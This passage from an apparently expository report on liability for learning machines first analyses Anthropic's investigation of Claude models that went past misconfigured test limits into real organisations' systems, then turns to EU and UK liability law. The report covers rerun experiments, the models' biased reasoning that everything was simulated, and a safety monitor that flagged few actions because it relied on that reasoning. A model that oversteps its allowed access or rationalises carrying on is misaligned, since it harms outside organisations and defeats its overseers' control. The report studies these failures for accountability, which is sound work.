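Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6 made a different mistake, about whether they had permission rather than whether the systems existed. When researchers paused Opus 4.7's run and questioned it, it said the company was real in 89 per cent of answers and that it had permission to be there in 75 per cent. When they asked who had given permission, it said every time that nobody had. The early Opus 4.6 also never described its surroundings as simulated, but 87 per cent of its reasoning passages treated the outside systems as part of the exercise.

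### How Anthropic changed its account

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's conduct matches what its developers intend). It wrote that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems to the operational one. The September assessment calls them recklessness and biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

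Anthropic also admitted that what the models wrote did not justify such strong claims about what they believed. It still considered the misconfiguration the proximate cause, and found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their task or tried to hide what they did.

The most encouraging July finding held up worst. Of the three models then under review, the internal research model was the newest and the only one that stopped when it recognised a real company. Anthropic cautiously took this as consistent with newer models behaving better. When Anthropic later restarted the model from that point many times, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts. If each block of ten actions carried an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would have needed about 120 more actions to have an even chance of stopping, but it might never have stopped if its decisions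 were closely correlated.

### The re-enactments

Anthropic relied mainly on reading the models' actions and written reasoning. To test what had led to a particular action, it also took the record of a run up to a chosen moment, changed something in it, and let the model continue from there. Comparing what the model did with and without the change shows how much the change mattered.

| Model | Change | Result |
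|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88 per cent of reruns instead of 11, but still acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | It never used the original route to publish the package, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative |
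| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | It stopped every time |
| Internal research model | A penalty-free way to abandon the task once the target was gone | It abandoned the task every time |
| Opus 4.7 | None | It acted against the company's system in 69 per cent of reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67 per cent |
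| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system prohibiting access | 23 per cent, almost all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A forceful instruction prohibiting access | 0 per cent |

These reruns come close to applying Porter and colleagues' test of causation. Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on the missing instruction, so whoever left it out contributed to the intrusion. Mythos 5 is harder to excuse because more evidence changed what it wrote about its surroundings but didn't change what it did until the evidence was conclusive.

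Anthropic also tested different models in the same situation. At the point where Mythos 5 had originally committed to publishing the package, it declined to go ahead in about 23 per cent of reruns, while the newer Opus 5 declined in all of them. The model's own tendencies were therefore a cause, as well as the setup. Newer models were not always better, since Opus 5 almost never declined at the corresponding point in the internal research model's run.

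The method has weaknesses, and Anthropic trusts it less than it trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions. When a rerun starts midway, the model's earlier actions affect what it does next. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. In the longer reruns, another Claude model invented the outside systems' responses, and language models graded most of the results. Anthropic trusts the differences between conditions more than the absolute percentages.

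It also built complete simulations of a misconfigured exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of these runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These figures are hard to interpret because the newer models did harm only after concluding, correctly in this case, that they were in a simulation.

### Looking for the cause in training

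Reruns can show what would have stopped a model, but not how it acquired the tendency. Anthropic found no single root cause in training, but suggests that models may tend to assume a simulation because so many of their training tasks are simulated. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real. These episodes occurred mainly in a group of tasks that involved operating websites and applications. Some of those tasks were flawed, which made the intended solution unavailable. The warehouse robot had a comparable problem if its recordings included no wet floors, because its training then gave it no experience of the conditions in which its assumption was dangerous.

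The assessment also attributes part of the problem to Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One had been trained on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure. The version without this training had slightly worse alignment scores, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose it because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the training made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers this choice a mistake. In a later experiment, a copy that received more of this training averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the chosen version.

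Part of the cause was a choice by people who had compared two versions and preferred the more convenient one, though Matthias would expect the cause of such an error to lie inside the network. They could hardly have foreseen the harmful package, but they knew they were leaving out training meant to teach the model when to stop. That knowledge was specific enough to call for a precaution, such as testing the model on an impossible task. Anthropic had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. It has since added one to its tests.

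### Searching 481 million records

Anthropic began looking for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic used AI agents to help search 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within a day. In August, while assembling records for an outside investigator, it discovered a set of runs that the search had missed, including one that contained the January incident with the early version of Opus 4.6.

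Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan selected 9.2 million (about 2 per cent) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four incidents is a weak test of the search. A search with an 80 per cent chance of catching each such incident would still catch all four about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). The people who designed the search also knew what those four looked like.

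Using Claude to review Claude adds another risk. Anthropic tested a separate monitor, based on Opus 4.8, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 50 per cent when Anthropic removed that reasoning. The robot arm's log could fail in the same way if it calculated the gripper's position from the faulty self-model. In both cases an investigator needs a record of events that doesn't depend on the system's own account.

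### Has anyone outside checked?

Anthropic examined its own models with its own tools and chose what to publish. As with Exponent's work for Cruise, the most convincing findings are those against the company: the missed incident, the regretted training decision and the retreat from the July account. Anthropic also published a transcript of the Mythos 5 run, which lets outsiders test its interpretation of the most serious case. Its judgement that the incidents revealed no new kind of misalignment is more favourable to the company, so it needs an independent check.

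METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the incidents, Infosecurity Magazine reported in September. The agreement lets METR see records from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. The work was to last eight weeks at first, with an option to extend it. Eight weeks from the announcement on 9 September was early November, but METR appears not to have published its findings by early December.

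METR has published two reviews on other subjects, both about Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had better terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether the conclusions depended on it. That review also disagreed with Anthropic, finding it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic's description of the incident investigation does not mention who controls publication.

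In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger thezvi found METR's account of the OpenAI incident far more revealing than OpenAI's own, which had left most of the important questions unanswered.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provides some independent evidence about Mythos 5. The institute deliberately gave the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's limits in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. An accidental connection was not to blame, which further weakens the July account.

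### Who has answered for the intrusions

Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". With this wording, it accepted a duty to prevent a repeat, but not liability to the organisations its models entered. Anthropic notified those organisations and offered help, and Irregular began its own investigation. Neither the July account nor the September one mentions compensation.

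The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into possible violations of consumer law. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, seeking documents on safety incidents, and Axios reported that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An inquiry under consumer law may deal more with what the companies told their customers than with the organisations' losses.

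Those organisations would have had trouble bringing a claim by themselves. The two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions and learned of them only because the company searched its records and told them. In a California lawsuit, AB 316 would stop Anthropic from arguing that Claude had caused the harm autonomously, and the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions of this kind. Both measures would help only victims who know which developer's model was involved.

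### Automated tracing with several agents

Each of the seven runs involved a single model, which makes the sequence of events fairly easy to follow. Harm is harder to trace when several agents give each other instructions. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes an automated method for tracing it, intended for settings such as factories where a planning program commands many robots.

In their system, every message carries its author's digital signature, cites the messages it responds to and states the effect it is meant to have. The software seals the messages in a record that reveals later tampering. After an accident, it first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for a smallest set of messages, X, whose removal would have prevented the harm, if necessary while holding another set, W, as it actually was. Each author of a message in X receives a degree of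 responsibility

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|),

where |X| and |W| are the numbers of messages in the two sets. An author involved in several such sets keeps the highest value. If one command alone made the difference, its author gets 1. If two robots each sent a command that would have been enough to injure a worker, removing one changes nothing and removing both prevents the injury, so each gets ½. The software reruns the incident without the suspected causes to confirm the result. Finally, it checks whether each participant breached a duty that someone had registered beforehand. Failing to send a required stop command can count as a cause too.

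Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems with planted faults, and on simulated robot accidents modelled on 42 public accident records. The error in the table is the total difference between the reported and true degrees of responsibility.

| Test | Audita | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics teams, error | 0.159 | 0.589 for a language model asked to name the culprit |
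| Simulated robot accidents, average error | 0 | 0.303 for the best language-model judges |
| 300 accidents with no culprit | Blamed nobody | Language-model judges always blamed somebody |
| Forged messages, 450 trials | Verdict unchanged | An innocent participant took the blame every time when the record was unsigned |
| 184 logs of failures that cannot be rerun, culprit correctly named | 40.8 per cent | 41.3 to 51.1 per cent for language-model judges |

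The most useful result for anyone considering using a chatbot to investigate accidents is that, when there was no culprit, the judges named someone even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. Audita's perfect score on robot accidents is less impressive, since the benchmark calculates the right answer from the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies. All the evidence comes from simulations, and Audita loses its advantage when it cannot rerun the events. The calculation also doubles in size with each additional suspect, and takes more than about a second when there are more than eight suspects.

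Audita's verdicts depend heavily on the registered duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8 per cent of cases. In the Claude incidents, if Mythos 5's only registered duty had been to find the flag, Audita would list it as a cause but not as culpable, much as Anthropic saw it in July. A duty to leave outsiders' systems alone would produce a verdict closer to the September judgement. If Anthropic or Irregular had a registered duty to check the connection, their failure to check it would count as well.

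Anthropic has since written down duties of this kind for outside testers. Its August rules require them to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed and to state which systems are off limits. Testers should also tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a misconfiguration gives the model internet access, the second sentence is false, but the model can still obey the first.

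## The European Union's new product liability directive

The European Union's rules on defective products date from 1985, when products rarely changed after they left the factory. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces them for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules. The directive originally gave the date as 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026.

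Liability remains strict under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), cited here in the version that went forward for adoption. The main change is that software now counts as a product. The recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide judges but are not binding, mention AI systems by name and include software that runs in the cloud. A company that develops an AI system is its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a robot is liable for its defects.

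### An accident on a pavement

In a hypothetical case, a Canadian company makes a delivery robot that learns a map of the pavements on its route. For each half-metre square, a network uses records of past trips to estimate how likely the square is to be clear, and the robot slows down where the estimate is low. A small Estonian firm supplies the network. A Dutch importer brings the robot into the EU in February 2027, and a supermarket in Leipzig uses it.

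In September the maker updates its robots with a retrained network, because they had been driving very slowly past places where a dustbin once stood. On one street in Leipzig, a café sets out tables every afternoon. Most of the robot's past trips there were in the morning, and the retrained network rates the space as clear all day. The robot drives in at full speed, detects a customer's foot too late and breaks her ankle.

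| Party | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Canadian maker | Liable as manufacturer, including for defects in the Estonian network |
| Dutch importer | Liable because the maker is outside the EU |
| Estonian software firm | Liable if its network made the robot defective, unless it proves that the robot's design or the maker's instructions were to blame |
| Supermarket | Not liable merely for using the robot, though national negligence law still applies |

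The customer can claim the full amount from the maker, the importer or the software firm, and those companies can then argue about their shares. In Florida, by contrast, Tesla owed only its own third of the compensatory damages in *Benavides*. Only the customer's own fault can reduce what the maker owes her, even if the supermarket's carelessness contributed to the accident.

### What the customer has to prove

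The claimant must prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration.

If a robot drives into a seated woman, her lawyer might start by arguing that this is an obvious malfunction. If the court agrees, the directive requires it to presume that the robot was defective. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. The maker might reply that she stuck her foot out at the last moment and that even a robot without a defect would have hit it. She would then need to know what was in the robot's map.

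Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can restrict who sees trade secrets and require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form. This form matters with a learned map because she could learn nothing from a file of network weights, but two pictures showing how the map represented the café's pavement before and after the update might settle the case.

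The recitals extend disclosure to documents that the defendant must create by compiling evidence it already holds. Countries are applying this differently. Denmark's draft law expressly allows courts to order this, while Finland's lets courts decide only how a party presents existing evidence (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*).

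If the maker fails to disclose the evidence it should, the court must presume that the robot was defective. That would have put more pressure on Tesla, which said for years that it did not have the crash data. The court must also presume a defect if the robot does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. According to the recitals, this applies when a robot lacks legally required equipment for recording its operation. A missing log could therefore help an injured person, even though the Machinery Regulation's logs exist only for the authorities.

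If a claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving her case because the evidence is complicated, and she shows that what she alleges is likely, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty. She doesn't have to explain how the network works or how its workings make her case hard to prove.

This lowers the standard of proof, since national courts often demand a high degree of probability. Suppose the maker's records show 2 collisions per 100,000 kilometres before the update and 10 afterwards. If nothing else changed, the share of the later collisions that would not have happened without the update is

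(10 − 2) / 10 = 80 per cent.

A judge who only has to find the claim likely should accept it on that evidence, though one who has to be almost certain might reject it. The maker can rebut the presumption, for example with video of the foot moving into the robot's path.

She also doesn't need to prove which of Wang and colleagues' six stages introduced the error. Too few afternoon recordings, a badly retrained network or a planner that relies too heavily on the map could each make the robot less safe than people may expect. The maker, however, needs to trace the error to use certain defences.

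### Products that keep learning

A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, people may legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour, so a company that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

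The EU's legislators did not dispute Matthias's claim that makers cannot predict everything such a machine will do. They treated a maker's decision to sell an unpredictable machine as a reason to hold the maker liable to pay compensation.

The maker doesn't automatically lose. A court considers the robot's ability to learn as one circumstance among several, and it still has to decide how much safety people can expect from a robot that learns. Correcting the map after the accident doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. A recall is relevant too, but it doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective.

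A maker can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but not if the defect was caused by software under the maker's control. Without this exception, the defence would suit makers of learning machines very well. The directive defines control broadly, so a maker has control if it supplies or authorises updates, or even if it only has the ability to supply them. The Canadian company would therefore be in control even if it had sent no update and the robot had learned the wrong map overnight. The recitals mention machine-learning algorithms alongside updates.

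A maker's continued control over a product also affects how safe it must be. A court considers when the product left the maker's control, so a robot sold in 2027 that still receives updates in 2032 may have to meet the safety expectations of 2032.

The maker can also be liable for failing to supply an update that safety requires, although the directive imposes no general duty to provide updates. Suppose the maker offers an update and the supermarket doesn't install it. If the robot was defective from the start, that doesn't protect the maker from the customer's claim. But if the robot became unsafe only because the supermarket ignored the update, the maker should not be liable, and the customer would have to sue the supermarket for negligence.

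Learning can legally turn a machine into a new product if it amounts to a substantial modification. Whether it does depends first on product-safety law, and the Machinery Regulation's own definition would apply if the robot counts as machinery. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. According to the recitals, an AI system's continuous learning can have this effect, and the modified product then counts as entering the market when the change is actually made.

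The café update was probably not substantial, because the robot still did the same job in much the same way. A larger change could have several consequences:

- Injured people normally lose their claims ten years after the product went on the market, or in February 2037 for this robot. A substantial modification in June 2031 would start a new period, ending in June 2041.
- A robot sold in 2025 might come under the new rules if an update substantially modified it in 2028. The recitals support this, but courts have yet to decide it.
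- If the supermarket substantially modified the robot by retraining its network without the maker's involvement, and then put it back to work, the supermarket would count as a manufacturer.

In that last situation, the supermarket could escape liability by proving that the defect related to a part it had not modified. This makes sense if the supermarket replaced a robot's battery and the defect was in an old wheel, but it works badly for a neural network, because retraining can alter predictions that nobody meant to change.

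The date of a modification may also be hard to establish. A map that changes slightly every night may be substantially different after a year, even though no single night's change was substantial.

A change that the maker foresaw in its risk assessment doesn't count as substantial under the general definition, so it doesn't restart the ten-year period. This gives makers a reason to assess risks carefully, but it could also tempt them to describe possible changes so vaguely that the assessment covers almost anything.

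### The development-risk defence

A maker escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. In *Development risks defence in the digital age*, Izquierdo Grau calls this development-risk defence one of the pillars of product liability law. Makers could also use it to revive Matthias's argument in a different form.

The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the maker cannot rely on its own engineers' ignorance. In a negligence case, the maker could argue that the test needed to find the fault was unreasonably expensive, but under this defence the cost seems not to matter if the test was possible.

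The defence should fail in the pavement case because engineers know that pavements change during the day, and an afternoon's test beside café tables would have revealed the error.

The case would be harder if the robot's map went wrong only when low sun, wet leaves and a certain pattern of paving stones occurred together. The maker could argue that no known method finds every dangerous combination in a trained network. The customer could reply that testing this combination would have revealed the failure.

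Whether the defence applies depends on what "could be discovered" means. If it means only that somebody could have run the right test, the defence would rarely apply to learned models. If there must also have been a known method that would lead engineers to that test, the defence could cover many of the failures that make learned models worrying. The first reading fits better with the recital on unexpected behaviour, but the directive's wording doesn't settle the question.

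The relevant period is also not entirely clear. The article refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or" while it was under the maker's control, whereas the recital explaining the defence mentions only the period of control. Under the recital's wording, a company that keeps updating its robots also has to keep up with research. The company's own records could defeat the defence too. If its robots had logged thirty near misses beside café tables since the update, it could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered the fault.

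Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence. They may also introduce new exclusions for specific categories of product if these serve the public interest and go no further than necessary. A government could therefore try to remove the defence for learning robots alone. It would first have to notify the European Commission and wait up to six months for its opinion.

Finland intends to continue excluding the defence altogether. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that have chosen to keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Some of these make exceptions, and the examples in Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) concern medicines and genetic engineering. The maker of a robot with the rare paving-stone fault might therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany.

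### Losses the directive does not cover

Only individuals can suffer compensable damage under the directive, and only certain kinds of damage count.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The customer's medical costs and lost wages | Yes |
| Her broken phone, which she also uses for work | Yes |
| Her broken laptop, if she uses it only for work | No |
| The café's lost trade that afternoon | No |
| Family photographs that a defective AI agent deletes | Yes, if restoring them costs money |
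| Deleted files that she uses partly for work | No |
| Money that a defective AI agent wastes | No |

The last exclusion matters most for software agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a €90 train journey, and it buys a non-refundable €2,400 flight instead. The agent is a product and may well be defective, but the directive gives the user no claim because the loss is purely financial and does not result from an injury, damaged property or lost data.

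They would have to rely on contract law, consumer law or negligence. The directive prohibits companies from using contracts to exclude the liability it creates, but this ban doesn't cover claims under other laws. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses themselves.

The boundary produces odd results. If an agent empties a user's savings account and the user develops medically recognised depression, the directive might cover the cost of treatment but not the lost savings.

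### Which countries have adopted the rules

Each member state has to write the directive into national law, a step known as transposition, by 9 December 2026. By late summer, according to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

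Germany has since joined the countries that are ready. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, the German parliament passed the law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria had consulted on a draft by 12 November, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Other countries may also have acted since the summer. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland has to implement the directive by the same deadline, although it is not in the EU.

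The café customer could use the new rules because her accident happened in Leipzig. In a country that missed the deadline, she might have to sue under the old national law, at least at first.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside this one, to cover claims based on fault, such as negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's breach of duty caused an AI system's harmful output.

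The proposal would have covered companies as well as individuals, and more kinds of damage than the product liability directive. A company, or a user whose agent had wasted their money, could have relied on it wherever national law compensates such losses, but would still have had to prove fault.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The subject came up again after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. The parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over it in a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026.

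Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that people call an exploding phone charger dangerous junk, not innovation, and hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

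Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. She accused the Greens and Socialists of living on another planet. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has also said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German member also from the centre right, was among those pointing to gaps in the law.

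The phone charger is a weak argument for a new act, because the product liability directive already treats AI much like a charger. If a defective AI system injures somebody, its maker has to pay. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is much stronger. The organisations that Claude entered could not claim under the directive, which compensates only individuals and does not cover data used for professional purposes. Anthropic might also be able to prove that it had never placed its internal research model on the market or put it into service, which is a complete defence. Even the person whose data an early version of Opus 4.6 read would have no claim under the directive, since it leaves privacy infringements to other laws.

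Kokalari's answer does not fill these gaps, because the AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and lets authorities enforce them. The Act can help some victims indirectly, since breaking a mandatory safety requirement can lead a court to presume that a product is defective. But victims cannot rely on requirements that do not yet apply, and Kokalari led Parliament's work on the package that delayed a core part of the Act.

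## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Great Britain has tried to settle who answers for a self-driving vehicle before it drives, whereas the EU directive leaves an injured person to look for a liable company after the accident. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every authorised vehicle to have a named company that answers for it, listed on a public register. The Act follows a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law. The scheme is not yet running, and the government expects to finish setting it up in late 2027.

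### The company, the operator and the person in the driving seat

A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in order to step in. The transport secretary applies the test to particular places and conditions, so a car might pass only for motorways in daylight. Uber's test car in Tempe and a Tesla on Autopilot would both fail because each needed a driver's attention.

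Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The company must be competent, financially sound and of good repute, but the Act doesn't require it to have built the car or trained the software. This continuing duty matters for learned models because the entity must answer for an update that makes a car drive past stopped school buses, as Waymo's did, whoever wrote it.

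A vehicle that travels with nobody in a position to drive also needs a licensed operator, which must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) compare this role to a bus operator's and mention maintenance, insurance and vehicle tracking. The operator would probably be responsible for remote assistance too.

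Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey. While the car is driving, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who commits no offence if the car drives illegally, for example by running a red light. The user must still be awake, fit to drive and off the phone, and remains responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts.

When the car needs the user to take over, it issues a transition demand, a warning with a deadline. The user's immunity ends when the deadline passes, unless the car then breaks the rules on coping safely with a user who doesn't respond. If the car creates a danger before handing back control, for example by swerving towards a cyclist, the user is liable only for driving worse than a careful and competent driver would have in that position.

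These rules reduce the risk that the user becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. But an accused user has to prove that the car was driving itself and that no deadline for taking back control had passed, and the proof will usually be in a log that the company controls. A test driver in Rafaela Vasquez's position gets no immunity, because a car that needs watching cannot pass the Act's self-driving test.

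### How well the car must drive

After the Cruise accident, no regulator established how the driverless car should have driven. The Act requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. These must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads to be safer overall.

The Law Commissions had considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and something safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded to their consultation wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else, so the Commissions recommended leaving the choice to the minister. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, proposes that self-driving cars be as safe as a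 careful and competent driver, the lowest level the Act allows.

Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard too low for machines that never get tired or drunk. The department replies that a careful and competent driver is already better than the average one, since the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. It adds that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one would go beyond a draft United Nations regulation and delay cars that could save lives.

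The Cruise accident is a useful test of this disagreement. The car clearly fell short of a careful driver when it drove on after the impact. The first impact is harder to judge, because a standard based on human drivers could excuse a car that reacted no faster than a person, much as Exponent excused this one.

The department wants to judge cars by how they behave, including whether they anticipate hazards, obey traffic rules and adapt to road conditions. Examiners can do this without interpreting a neural network. The government did not think explainability needed its own principle, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. For a learned model, that conclusion depends heavily on which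 situations the examiners test. The Act also requires the transport secretary to monitor the vehicles on the road and publish an annual report, which may reveal errors that the tests missed.

### Penalties for bad driving and for bad information

A car commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence if a person were in control, assuming nothing could be proved about that person's state of mind. The regulator therefore doesn't have to ask what the car intended or whether an engineer was careless.

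After a single infraction, the transport secretary can order the entity to change its practices, fine it, or make it compensate other road users, even for annoyance. The secretary can also restrict or withdraw the car's authorisation, or suspend it on suspicion while officials investigate. A British transport secretary could require a company to keep its cars off the road at certain hours, which the school district in Austin could only ask Waymo to do.

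The Act creates no offence of dangerous driving by a company. If a car kills somebody and the company has been honest with the regulator, the company faces these civil sanctions and any older offences that apply, such as corporate manslaughter. The new crimes for companies mostly concern information. According to the Explanatory Notes, the safety system relies heavily on what companies tell the regulator, and the Law Commissions found gaps in the existing offences.

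| Conduct | Longest prison term |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the regulator's formal demand for information, or answering it falsely | 2 years |
| Giving false safety information, or withholding information the company had to provide | 5 years |
| The same, if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures somebody | 14 years |
| Running a driverless vehicle without authorisation or a licensed operator, if it kills somebody | Life |
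| Marketing likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised car can drive itself | 2 years |

Cruise's failure to report the dragging would fit the five-year offence. The 14-year offence would require a later accident of the same kind, because Cruise withheld the information only after the pedestrian was injured.

A company can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions to avoid giving false information or leaving something out. This gives it a reason to test its models. If it tells the regulator that its car handles wet roads but has never tested the car on one, it will struggle to prove that it took those precautions.

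The government may require each company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information it supplies. If the company commits one of the first two offences in the table, the nominee commits it too, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions. The 14-year offence seems to apply to the nominee as well, since they then count as having committed the basic offence. Senior managers commit the basic offence only if they consented to or connived in it. The nominee must agree to the role, but could still become a moral crumple zone if the engineers keep them uninformed. A sensible nominee would insist on access to the test results and the power to hold back a report.

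### Why the victim need not explain the model

An older law, the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (2018), requires the insurer to pay compensation for deaths, injuries and most damage to other people's property if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself.

Suppose a self-driving car in Leeds predicts that a cyclist will wait at a junction, and hits her when she doesn't. A court finds her 25 per cent responsible because she was riding without lights, so the insurer owes her £300,000 of her £400,000 losses. She has to prove that the car was driving itself, that it at least partly caused the accident, and what she lost. She doesn't have to show why the network predicted that she would wait, that the car was defective or that anybody was careless.

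*The road ahead*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says a claimant need only prove that the vehicle was "at fault". The 2018 Act requires less, only that the vehicle caused the accident. If the claimant was partly to blame, however, the court treats the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault and weighs it against the claimant's, which it can do by looking at how the car drove.

The insurer must pay an injured third party even if the car's owner ignored a safety-critical software update, though it may be able to recover the money from the owner. An owner injured in the same crash might get nothing if the policy excludes such cases.

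The scheme treats victims unequally. The cyclist would have had to prove negligence if a human driver had hit her in the same way. The best justification for the difference is that she would need experts and the company's data to examine a network, whereas a court can question a driver and compare the answers with ordinary experience.

### The dispute between insurer and manufacturer

Once the insurer's liability to the cyclist is settled, anyone else who would have been liable to her is liable to the insurer instead. The legal scholar Goudkamp describes the system as strict liability for insurers with a right to bring secondary claims. The insurer can sue the manufacturer, but it must prove the negligence or defect that the cyclist didn't have to prove. It cannot use the EU's new presumptions of defect, because Great Britain still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based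 on the EU's 1985 rules. The manufacturer can also raise the development-risk defence.

An insurer is better equipped for this dispute than an injured cyclist because it can hire experts and handles claims from many accidents. The 2024 Act also allows the government to require the self-driving entity to share information with insurers.

Still, the claim may not be worth bringing. In England the loser usually pays most of both sides' legal costs. Suppose each side would spend £150,000 and the insurer has a 40 per cent chance of winning back the £300,000. If the loser pays everything, the average result of suing is

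0.4 × £300,000 − 0.6 × £300,000 = −£60,000,

where the second £300,000 is the combined legal costs. If the same software had caused ten such accidents and one trial could settle them all, the result would be

0.4 × £3,000,000 − 0.6 × £300,000 = £1,020,000.

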